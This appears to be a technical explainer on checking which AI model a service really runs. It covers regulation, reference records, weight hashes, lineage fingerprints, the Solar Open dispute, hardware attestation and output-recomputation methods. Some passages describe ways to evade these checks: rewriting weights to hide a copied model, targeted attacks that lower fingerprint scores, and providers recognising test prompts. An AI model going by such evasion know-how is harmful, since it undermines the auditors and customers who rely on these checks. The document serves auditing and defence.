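The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained them, among other duties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

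The Commission's guidelines explain how it decides whether a modified model is a new one. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission considers a model to begin with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. It treats any later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so a provider's own fine-tune or 4-bit copy is not a new one.

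This is close to the descent claim. It may be broader, because the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and a distilled model can have entirely new weights. If both versions of Maverick came from one pre-training run, they would be a single model on this reading, even though they ranked about thirty places apart on the leaderboard.

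The Commission applies a different test when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. As a rough guide, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations for an original with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other.

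The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold, according to its *General FAQ*. A company whose fine-tuning exceeds it has to document only its own changes and new training data.

None of the four identity claims is about computing power. Evidence of descent can show a regulator whose model a company started from, but the regulator needs the company's records or an estimate to determine the amount of further training. Computing power is also a poor guide to changes in behaviour, because a short fine-tune that removed a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests could fall far below the threshold. A comparison of outputs could still matter in such a case, since the Commission calls the threshold indicative and promises to assess cases individually.

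California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) can require new disclosures when a developer updates its own model. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, a count that includes any later fine-tuning. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

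The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires these larger developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a change is big enough to need a report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such document and also serves as the company's public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice.

The same-file claim is too strict for this rule because re-saving a file is not a substantial modification, and the descent claim is too loose because every updated version descends from the last one. The same-outputs claim fits best if the tests cover dangerous capabilities as well as everyday answers. The developer in effect chooses the tolerance. It is less clear whether a new system prompt or set of tools could count as a modification. The law's examples of material modifications include fine-tuning and reinforcement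 learning (training by reward), which both change the weights, but its definition of an AI model is broad enough that one could argue prompts and tools count too.

Neither set of rules gives much help to a customer whose reseller serves a 4-bit copy of somebody else's model without saying so. Quantising a finished model takes little or no training, so the reseller would normally not become a provider under the EU guidelines or a frontier developer in California. The customer would have to rely on a contract or on other laws.

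### The reference record

Before running any test, the auditor should write down exactly what the reference is and how it ran. Otherwise a provider can blame any mismatch on an unrecorded setting, and an auditor can try different settings until the result looks right.

| Item to record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Weight hash | It identifies the exact file and reveals any later change to it. |
| Tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens | A different version can turn the same words into different tokens. |
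| Prompt template | One missing marker can ruin the answers, as it did for Kimi K2 on vLLM. |
| System prompt | It changes the answers without changing the weights. |
| Precision, in storage and in use | The software may round the weights after reading them from a matching file. |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-k and top-p change how often each answer appears. |
| Software version and hardware | They affect rounding, default settings and bugs. |
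| Tool configuration | The available tools affect what the model does, and the host may repair or block its tool calls. |
| Stored reference outputs | They give a behavioural check something to compare with, even after the original service has gone. |

The stored outputs need the most planning. The auditor should collect many answers to each prompt and record the date and, if the service supplies them, the token probabilities. Running the reference twice and comparing the two batches also helps in setting the tolerance. If the batches differ by 0.01 through chance alone, a tolerance of 0.005 would reject the reference itself. Keeping some prompts secret makes it harder for a provider to recognise the test and send those requests to the genuine model.

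For a closed model, an outside auditor can usually record only the provider's exact version name, the settings the auditor chose and the outputs on a given date. That record can support a claim that the service still behaves as it did on that date, but not a claim that it runs particular weights.

The record should also list what the provider may change. An honest host might update its software or choose among several system prompts, so a fair test has to allow for every permitted combination (a composite null hypothesis, in statistical terms). A complete claim might read: "From 1 to 31 March, this endpoint ran the weights with this hash at 16-bit precision, using the recorded template and either of two listed system prompts. At temperature 1, its next-token probabilities on these 500 prompts stayed within a total variation distance of 0.02 of the reference under the same system prompt."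 Checking the first sentence requires evidence about the file and the running software, while a behavioural check can test the second.

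## Checking the weights

If an auditor can obtain the suspect model's weight file, an exact check will show whether it is identical to the reference file. If the files differ, a lineage fingerprint can still show whether one model descends from the other.

### Hashes and signatures

A weight hash is the output of a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, run on a model's weight file. SHA-256 reads the file in 64-byte blocks and scrambles each block into a running 256-bit value. The final value is the hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an auditor can compare two 50-gigabyte files by comparing their 64-character hashes.

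The reference hash has to come from a source the auditor trusts, because an attacker who controls a download site can replace both the weight file and the hash printed next to it. Digital signatures help with this. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a release, the developer hashes the files and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. A user hashes the downloaded files and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash. Nobody can produce a signature that passes this check without the private key.

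The signature should cover the tokenizer and prompt template as well as the weights, since the errors with Kimi K2 on vLLM arose largely in the files that accompany the weights. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the key approved these exact files, but not that the model is safe or behaves well.

Auditors also need to know what a published identifier covers. The page for the model *GLM 5.3* on the hosting site Hugging Face lists a 40-digit code labelled "sha". This code identifies a version of the whole repository, including its documentation, so correcting a typo in the description changes the code but not the weights. It is safer to record the hash of each weight file.

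Other harmless steps besides splitting a weight file also change its hash. Re-saving a model may store its matrices in a different order, and changing the number format changes the bytes even if every value stays the same. In hexadecimal, the number 1 is 3F80 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and 3F800000 in the standard 32-bit format. Every bfloat16 number has an exact 32-bit equivalent, so converting to 32 bits loses nothing, but it doubles the file's size and changes its hash. Converting from 32 bits to 16 usually rounds the values too.

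An auditor can avoid these false mismatches by sorting the matrices by name, converting them to an agreed format and hashing only the numbers. This hash stays the same after re-saving, splitting or lossless conversion. But any training or quantisation changes it, and altering one weight changes it as completely as substituting a different model. To test whether one model was derived from another, the auditor needs a measurement that changes gradually as the weights do.

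### Rewrites that leave the outputs unchanged

The obvious check is to compare the two models' weights directly and measure how similar they are. This works on a fine-tune whose maker hasn't tried to disguise it, but someone who wants to hide a copied model can easily defeat the check.

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called its hidden state, and updates the list in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The weights of both parts form matrices, or tables of numbers, that multiply the hidden state.

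The feed-forward part consists of many small units called neurons, and their order doesn't affect the output. For example, a network with one input x might have two neurons, which compute max(0, 2x) and max(0, x). The output is three times the first result plus five times the second, so x = 1 gives 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11. Swapping the neurons changes the input weights from (2, 1) to (1, 2) and the output weights from (3, 5) to (5, 3). All four positions in the file now hold different numbers, but x = 1 still gives 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 11. In matrix form, reordering the neurons with a permutation matrix P replaces the input weights W₁ with W₁P and the output weights W₂ with P⁻¹W₂, and the two changes cancel.

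Rotations can also change some of the weights in the attention mechanism without changing its output. One matrix, W_V, converts the hidden state into an internal set of coordinates, and another, W_O, converts the result back, so only their combined effect matters. Suppose W_V is (3, 4) and W_O is (1, 2), so that an input of 1 gives 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. Rotating the internal coordinates by about 53 degrees changes W_V to (5, 0) and W_O to (2.2, 0.4), but the output is still 5 × 2.2 + 0 × 0.4 = 11.

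These rewrites need no training, and they make a direct comparison of weights unreliable. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, reordered the feed-forward neurons, attention coordinates and hidden-state coordinates of Qwen2.5-7B. The reordered model computes the same function as the original, but the cosine similarity between their weights was only 0.09, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means that they are perpendicular. For Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was 0.04.

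A lineage fingerprint resembles the core-genome comparison that identified the Infantis variants. But bacteriology offers little guidance here, because someone can change all of a model's weights to hide its ancestry, and bacteriologists don't encounter whole genomes rewritten for that purpose.

### HuRef and products of matrices

HuRef, a method that Boyi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, multiplies matrices together so that such rewrites cancel. Let X be a table of the input vectors for a chosen set of tokens. For the attention matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O and the feed-forward matrices W₁ and W₂ of a layer, HuRef computes three products:

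X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ,  X W_V W_O Xᵀ,  X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ

The raised T means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. If someone rotates the internal coordinates by R, W_V becomes W_V R and W_O becomes Rᵀ W_O. R Rᵀ is the identity matrix, so the second product stays the same. Reordering the neurons cancels in the third product in the same way. Reordering the hidden state changes both X and the weights, and the two changes cancel. The auditor then computes the cosine similarity between the two models' products.

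Tang and colleagues tested HuRef using 4,096 rare tokens and the last two layers. This gives six tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, 384 MiB in total, regardless of the model's size. HuRef's similarity stayed at 1.0000 under the reorderings that had ruined the direct comparison.

HuRef was less reliable after heavy retraining. The team compared Llama-2-7B with versions that other developers had trained further. HuRef's similarity score was 0.999 for WizardMath, which had 1.8 billion tokens of further training, but 0.46 for a Chinese version with 13 billion and 0.02 for Code Llama with 500 billion. The last score makes Code Llama look unrelated to the model it came from. Comparing Code Llama's weights directly with the original's still gave 0.53, because nobody had reordered them.

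### Spectral fingerprints

Several newer methods use singular values. A matrix turns a unit circle of input vectors into an ellipse (or the equivalent in more dimensions), and the singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's axes. Rotating or reordering coordinates may turn the ellipse, but its axes stay the same length. In the rotation example, W_V has one singular value, 5, both as (3, 4) and as (5, 0).

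A method based on singular values can withstand reordering but still fail under rescaling. Doubling W_V and halving W_O leaves the output unchanged but doubles the singular values of W_V and halves those of W_O.

Chen and colleagues, whose three degrees of relatedness appeared earlier, reduce each matrix W to one number:

t(W) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

where σ₁ to σₙ are its singular values. They calculate t for the same type of matrix in every layer, which gives a profile of how it varies with depth. If one model has more layers, they stretch the shorter profile to match. They then compute the correlation between the two models' profiles and average it over seven types of matrix. They call the result Trace.

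Trace was tested on 57 pairs of models. The advertised total of over 110 includes repeats of these comparisons with slight random noise added to the weights. The 27 unrelated pairs scored 0.31 on average, and the ten pairs from the same series, such as two sizes of Qwen2.5, averaged 0.65. All 20 pairs with a shared base scored at least 0.997, while no other pair scored above 0.930, so Trace separated the shared-base pairs from all the others.

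The method was less reliable at telling a related series from an unrelated one. Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral model, which come from different companies, scored 0.62, while the two sizes of Llama 2 scored 0.45. The random noise reduced the score for two sizes of Google's Gemma from 0.62 to 0.03, but changed the shared-base scores by no more than 0.001.

Trace scores every descendant close to 1, so it can't show how much a descendant has changed. For models with the same architecture, Chen and colleagues also compare the 256 directions with the largest singular values in each matrix, stored as U_a for one model and U_b for the other. The singular values of U_aᵀU_b are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions, so 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. The score averages the three smallest cosines for each matrix, then averages the three lowest-scoring layers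 for each matrix type, which makes it sensitive to small local changes.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 after fine-tuning on a tenth of a set of 52,000 example instructions, and 0.889 after fine-tuning on the full set. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.947 when quantised to 8 bits and 0.357 when quantised to 4 bits. But three versions of Qwen3-14B with further training also scored about 0.36, so a low score alone can't distinguish quantisation from further training.

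He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, use a smaller fingerprint. They examine only the gate matrix, which controls how strongly each feed-forward neuron contributes. They keep its r largest singular values, divide each by their total to get shares p₁ to p_r, and compute

f = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

The value f is roughly the number of directions that the matrix uses. Four equal singular values give f = 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. Because f depends only on shares of the total, multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change it. The team averages f within each of eight groups of layers, from the first to the last, so the fingerprint is eight numbers. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their fingerprints.

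On a first set of 29 pairs, every related pair scored above 0.91 and every unrelated pair below 0.23. The method made mistakes on a larger set of 120 pairs, drawn from 25 models. With r = 64 and a threshold of 0.9, it correctly identified 27 of the 30 related pairs (90% power) and wrongly classified 4 of the 90 unrelated pairs as related (a 4.4% false-alarm rate). With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, power fell from 83% at r = 64 to 43% at r = 128.

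A deliberate attack lowered the similarity between two models' weights more than random noise did. When He and colleagues altered the four strongest directions in the gate matrices of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 2% of each matrix's overall size, its similarity to Qwen2.5-7B fell to 0.65. Random changes of the same size left it close to 1. The attack also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 12%. A gentler attack lowered the similarity to 0.89 and raised perplexity by only 3%.

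### Comparing activations

An auditor with the weights can also run both models on the same prompts and compare their activations, the numbers they compute while producing an answer. This still counts as a weight check because it requires access to the models' internals and doesn't use their answers.

REEF, published in 2025, uses 200 prompts and records each model's hidden state at a particular layer. It then makes a 200-by-200 table for each model, showing how similar every pair of prompts looks inside that model. Comparing these tables avoids having to match up the models' coordinates. If K and L are the two tables after centring (adjusting them so that every row and column averages zero), the similarity is

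CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) × tr(LL))

where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. CKA stands for centred kernel alignment. It is 1 if the tables are identical up to scale.

Tang and colleagues found two problems with it. The first is statistical. They generated two independent sets of 200 random vectors, with 8,192 numbers per vector, and got a CKA of 0.976. With so few vectors and so many dimensions, each vector resembles only itself, so both tables consist mostly of their diagonals and look alike. A corrected formula that ignores the diagonals gave 0.001.

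The correction did not solve the second problem, which is that training makes unrelated models alike. Seven models from different families had an average corrected CKA of 0.69. When the team replaced their weights with random numbers, the average fell to 0.46. Models trained on similar text apparently learn to treat the same prompts as similar to one another.

REEF's usual threshold for calling two models related is 0.5. At that threshold, it called all 672 unrelated pairs in the team's main test related. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the scores of related and unrelated pairs would still overlap. Even with the corrected formula, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 against the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version.

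The team's own method, TrFP, follows how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. For each prompt, let h₀ be the last token's hidden state on entering the first layer and h_l its hidden state after l layers. The method calculates three quantities for each layer:

ρ_l = ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖ / ‖h_l‖

δ_l = ρ_l − ρ_{l−1}

e_l = ‖h_{l+1} − h₀‖

The bars mean the length of a vector. The first quantity, ρ, is the length of the layer's change divided by the length of the state it started from. The second is the difference between that ratio and the previous layer's, and the third is how far the state has moved from the start. Suppose a layer moves the hidden state from (3, 4) to (3, 9). The starting length is 5 and the change has length 5, so ρ is 1. If somebody swaps the coordinates, the state moves from (4, 3) to (9, 3), and ρ is still 1.

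TrFP then subtracts the average over all prompts at each layer, so that the comparison depends on differences between prompts rather than on what they have in common. It rescales the three quantities, computes the cosine similarity between the two models for each prompt and layer, and averages the results. A score of at least 0.5 counts as evidence of descent.

The test covered 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. TrFP classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs correctly. On the same pairs, HuRef missed 6% of the related ones and had no false alarms.

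An attacker who knew TrFP's prompts could train a copied model to score close to −1 on them. On prompts the attacker hadn't seen, the copy still scored above 0.5, so an auditor using this method has to keep the prompts secret.

### Error rates for the newer methods

The table shows how the three methods from 2026 performed. Their scores are on different scales, so a 0.90 from one isn't comparable with a 0.90 from another.

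| | Trace | Gate-matrix fingerprint | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Chen and colleagues | He and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
| Pairs tested | 57 | 120 | 770 |
| Related pairs missed | None, with any threshold between 0.930 and 0.997 | 10%, at 0.9 | None, at 0.5 |
| Unrelated pairs accepted | None | 4.4% | None |
| Score after fine-tuning | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.973 to 1.000 | 0.9996 on average |
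| Score after quantisation | 1.000 at 8 and 4 bits | 0.911 at 8 bits, 0.926 at 4 bits | 0.880 on average |
| Score after merging | 1.000 | Not tested | 0.806 on average |

The perfect results are less reliable than they look. The 672 unrelated pairs in the TrFP test come from only seven families, which form 21 cross-family combinations. Many of the pairs are near-duplicates, so the test gives little evidence of how TrFP would perform on an eighth family with an unusual design. He and colleagues' work shows how much a larger test can change the results.

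The merging tests were also fairly easy. Chen and colleagues merged two fine-tunes of the same base model, and the TrFP test used a merge of three models descended from Mistral 7B. The high scores show that merging preserves evidence of a common base, but not that an auditor could work out which fine-tunes went into the merge.

### The Solar Open dispute

In January 2026, a public accusation in South Korea depended on what counts as a high similarity score. Five teams were competing in a government-sponsored contest to build AI models from scratch. One of them, the startup Upstage, unveiled its model Solar Open 100B on 30 December. Two days later Seok-hyeon Ko, chief executive of another startup, Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

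Ko's evidence came from the normalisation weights. A normalisation step scales the hidden state to a standard size and then multiplies each of its numbers by a separate weight. Both models have 4,096 such weights per step. Ko reported a very high cosine similarity between the two models' weights. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* gives the original figure as 96.8%, while Sionic AI's later reassessment, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, gives it as 0.99.

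Either number sounds conclusive, but normalisation weights normally start at 1 and remain mostly positive during training. Any two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction. An invented example with four weights per model shows the effect:

| Model | Weights | Weights minus their mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 1.10, 0.90, 1.10 | −0.10, 0.10, −0.10, 0.10 |
| B, unrelated to A | 0.90, 0.90, 1.10, 1.10 | −0.10, −0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
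| C, a fine-tune of A | 0.91, 1.09, 0.90, 1.10 | −0.09, 0.09, −0.10, 0.10 |

The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is

cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²)

For A and B, the top of the fraction is 0.81 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 1.21 = 4.00 and the bottom is 4.04, so the cosine similarity is 0.99, even though knowing which of A's weights are high doesn't help you predict which of B's are. Applying the same formula to the last column gives the Pearson correlation. For A and B, the top is now 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01, so the correlation is 0. For A and C, the cosine similarity is almost exactly 1 and the correlation is 0.999. The correlation distinguishes the fine-tune (C) from the unrelated model (B), while the cosine similarity makes both look like copies of A.

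Sionic AI's reassessment applied this correction to the real models. It also added two comparisons the original accusation needed: INTELLECT-3, which its developer openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 on average, 0.99 in the closest layer | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |
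| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The 0.99 figures for Phi appear to come from the closest layer rather than an average. Two unrelated sets of 4,096 weights typically have a chance correlation of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, positive or negative. Solar Open's correlation with GLM is therefore about what unrelated models would show.

Comparing mismatched layers gave another reason to doubt that Solar Open came from GLM. If it had, its tenth layer should have resembled GLM's tenth layer much more than GLM's thirtieth, but the average cosine similarity was 0.95 for matching layers and 0.94 for mismatched ones.

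Sionic AI found that fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of the normalisation weights in INTELLECT-3's first three layers, though the changes were small enough to leave the correlation with GLM's weights close to 1. If the developer had frozen the normalisation weights during fine-tuning, the comparison would have been less useful, because they would match GLM's exactly whatever happened to the rest of the model.

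Even so, a correlation near zero doesn't prove that Solar Open was independent. Somebody could copy GLM and reorder its hidden-state coordinates, which would destroy the correlation without changing the outputs. The averages are evidence against a simple reordering, because reordering weights doesn't change their average, and the normalisation weights before the attention step average about 1.0 in GLM and 0.3 to 0.4 in Solar Open. But a copier could rescale the weights as well. Sionic AI therefore concluded that normalisation weights alone can't show whether one model derives from another, and recommended further tests with HuRef and REEF. Given Tang and colleagues' results, REEF at its usual threshold could easily have produced the same false accusation.

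### Upstage's training records

Upstage responded on 2 January with a briefing that it streamed online. According to Digital Today, its chief executive, Sunghoon Kim, disclosed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. These records are better evidence of a model's origin than any similarity score. A model trained from scratch predicts text very badly at first and then improves, while a copied model would normally predict well from the start. The checkpoints should also show the weights developing. Such records can be faked, but an outsider can test them by repeating the training between two checkpoints and comparing the result with the later one.

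Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. Kim fairly criticised Ko's evidence because the disputed weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model, but then concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different. Ko's comparison had not examined those weights, so it couldn't show that they differed. Kim also said that Solar Open's tokenizer shares about 80,000 of its 196,000 entries (41%) with the other model's, while tokenizers of the same family share more than 70%. That is evidence that the tokenizer was built separately, but a company can replace a tokenizer and keep most of a model's weights.

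The two models do have similar designs. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) says the company deliberately kept part of its design close to GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Solar Open's feed-forward part has 128 blocks, called experts, from which the model chooses eight for each token, plus one more that it always uses. Models can share this layout without sharing trained weights, and the competition's rule was about the weights. Kim said a from-scratch model could borrow architectural ideas but not another model's trained weights.

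Ko apologised within two days of making the accusation and, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, deleted the original report. In a statement reproduced in Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*, Ko accepted that cosine similarity between layer values was not enough to conclude that the models shared weights, and apologised for raising the suspicion without rigorous verification.

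Running the same calculation on one unrelated model, such as Phi, would have avoided the mistake by showing that 0.99 was unremarkable. Other measures need the same calibration. Chen and colleagues tested an older fingerprint that compares how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer. It gave 0.956 for Llama 2 and an unrelated DeepSeek model, and at least 0.997 for models with a shared base. An auditor who saw only the 0.956 might also have made a false accusation. Auditors should test a measure on many unrelated models, preferably with the same architecture and size as the suspect, and on known descendants with different amounts of retraining. They should set the threshold before they know the suspect's score.

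### Partial descent and the limits of a match

A second dispute in the same competition involved only the vision encoder in Naver Cloud's model, the part that processes images. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* reports claims that this encoder had both a high cosine similarity and a high correlation with one from Alibaba's Qwen, so the match remained after subtracting the means. Naver replied that the encoder was a kind of tool that it could replace with its own. The organisers later eliminated Naver Cloud, a decision that The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project* connects to the controversy. A fingerprint covers only the layers it is computed from, so one computed from the language layers alone would have missed the shared encoder.

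Upstage's next model is a more complicated case. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the model started with 5.69 billion weights from Solar Open 1 and learned the rest through full pre-training. It has 250 billion weights, so only about 2% of them started with inherited values. It still meets the definition of descent, but a fingerprint that depends on the other 98% could give a low score, and so could one that examines the inherited weights if training has changed them enough. A regulator or licensor who cares about such cases needs to say how much inheritance counts, and the auditor needs to compare the two models part by part.

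A low similarity score between two models' weights can mean that the models are unrelated, that somebody retrained or disguised a copy, or that the inherited part is small. A high score, if the auditor has calibrated it, is good evidence of a shared base, but it doesn't show which model came first.

Checking the weights also doesn't show whose answers a model learned to imitate. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the outputs of its R1 model, but started from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the distilled model's Trace score against that base is 0.999. An investigator would need other evidence, such as training records, to find out whether a company had trained on R1's outputs.

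Models that share a base can also behave quite differently. Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version have a Trace score of 0.998, although the base model mainly continues text and the tuned version follows requests. A safety evaluator therefore can't use a lineage fingerprint in place of a hash. Even a matching hash identifies only the file the auditor examined, which may not be the one the service is running.

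## Tying the checked weights to the running service

Checking a weight file more carefully can't show whether the service is running it, so the auditor needs evidence from the service itself.

### The argument for hardware

Cai, Shi and colleagues argue in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that customers can't reliably get this evidence from answers alone. They trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four open models from those of their 8-bit copies. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmarks also helped little. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

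Comparing answers word for word didn't work either. The team sent 100 questions to several hosts of two open models, requested greedy decoding, and ran the same questions on its own copies of the models. The hosts' answers never exactly matched the answers from the team's copies.

Token probabilities gave a stronger signal, but they varied slightly with the software and the type of GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models. Four of the 11 services in the team's March 2025 survey didn't disclose these probabilities. In the abstract of a later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the team calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends hardware instead.

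### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter them. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software and data it has loaded. Cai and colleagues describe a service that combines a TEE on the main processor with one on the GPU and encrypts the traffic between them.

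The attestation depends on a chain of hashes. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system, a small start-up program and the start-up options. The start-up program then checks the hash of the disk that holds the inference software, and the inference software checks the hash of the weights before using them. The hardware signs the resulting measurement, and a customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value expected from the published software. The service also creates an encryption key inside the TEE, which lets customers confirm that their connection ends there and not at another machine.

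The provider has to own suitable hardware and publish its inference software, but it can keep the weights private. Anyone can compute the expected weight hash for an open model, but customers of a closed model can learn only whether the service still loads the same file under the same name. That would be enough for the hospital to tell whether the weights had changed since it approved the model, if it had saved an attestation at the time.

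Running a model in a TEE slows it modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one GPU, with and without the TEE. With 64 simultaneous requests, the TEE reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3%. With a single request, the reduction was 15%. The test doesn't measure the slowdown for larger models that need many GPUs to exchange data.

An attestation covers only what the measurement includes:

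| Setting | Usually covered? |
|---|---|
| Operating system and inference software | Yes |
| Weights | Yes, if the software hashes them on loading |
| Tokenizer and prompt template | Only if they are on the measured disk or the software hashes them too |
| Precision in use | Only if the measurement includes the option that selects it |
| System prompt and default sampling settings | Usually not, because the operator can supply them after start-up |
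| Tools, filters and routing on other machines | No |

Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that customers have to rely on the maker's signing keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as timing. Attestation also works only on certain GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's white paper on its H100 GPU excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the guarantee, but a dishonest provider may have physical access to the machine.

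### Why rerunning a model gives different results

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on a chip maker can repeat the service's computation and compare the results. Even if the service is honest, the results rarely match exactly, because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added.

In a busy service, the order in which the GPU adds numbers changes from moment to moment, because the software processes several customers' requests in a batch and the order may depend on the batch's size. The same question can therefore get slightly different scores at different times. The type of GPU, the software version and the way the provider splits the model across GPUs also affect the order. In mixture-of-experts models, other requests in the batch can also affect which experts process a token.

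These tiny differences matter when two tokens nearly tie. If their scores are 4.003 and 4.001, an error of 0.003 in either can reverse the order, and every later token is then based on a different choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. *MarginGate* (2026) found that batching usually changes a token only at such near-ties. Rechecking the 19% of steps with the closest scores was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answers repeatable.

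Providers can remove much of this variation. Some inference software keeps the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size, which gives identical results on identical hardware. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens at full speed, periodically replays a fixed number of them in a fixed order, and goes back if the replay differs. In *EigenAI* (2026), independent parties settle disputes by rerunning a request and comparing the results bit by bit. This requires everyone to use matching hardware and software, so an auditor with a different setup has to accept some differences in the results.

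### Comparing activations with TOPLOC

In TOPLOC, a method from 2025, the provider keeps a compact record of the model's activations as it answers. Karvonen and colleagues describe the record as the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the final hidden state, which TOPLOC encodes as a polynomial to save space. A verifier who has the weights runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the record.

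The verifier can process all the tokens at once because the answer already exists, while the provider had to generate them one at a time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC while training a model on machines the organisers didn't control, and reports that checking was up to 100 times faster than generating. The organisers could also check a random sample of batches, since contributors didn't know which batches would be checked. They rewarded valid work and penalised invalid work.

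TOPLOC uses a single tolerance for all models, which Karvonen and colleagues report is too loose to catch small changes such as quantisation. When they fitted a threshold to each model instead, they detected 4-bit quantisation from TOPLOC's records after relatively few tokens.

The same team's alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the hidden state by a random matrix to compress it to a few numbers, then measures the distance between the provider's numbers and the verifier's. The team compared it with TOPLOC on a service that stored its intermediate results for earlier tokens in 8 bits. To detect the 8-bit storage almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.3 bytes of records per token and TOPLOC needed 0.6. For a Qwen model run on one type of GPU and checked on another, Activation-DiFR needed 7 bytes and TOPLOC needed 32.

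A matching record shows that the claimed weights produce the recorded activations when they process the text. It doesn't show that the model generated the text, so INTELLECT-2 checked sampling separately.

### Recomputing tokens with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, covers sampling too and needs no activation records. Sampling software gets its randomness from a generator that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Most inference software adds one of these numbers to each token's score and picks the highest total:

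chosen token = the i with the largest z_i + T g_i

Here z_i is the token's score, T is the temperature and g_i is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win with exactly the probability that the standard formula gives it. A verifier who has the weights, settings and seed can compute the token the provider should have chosen. The divergence is the gap between the verifier's highest total and the total for the token c that the provider returned:

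d = max_i (z_i + T g_i) − (z_c + T g_c)

It is zero when they agree. The verifier computes each token using the provider's own text up to that point, so one mismatch doesn't affect the rest.

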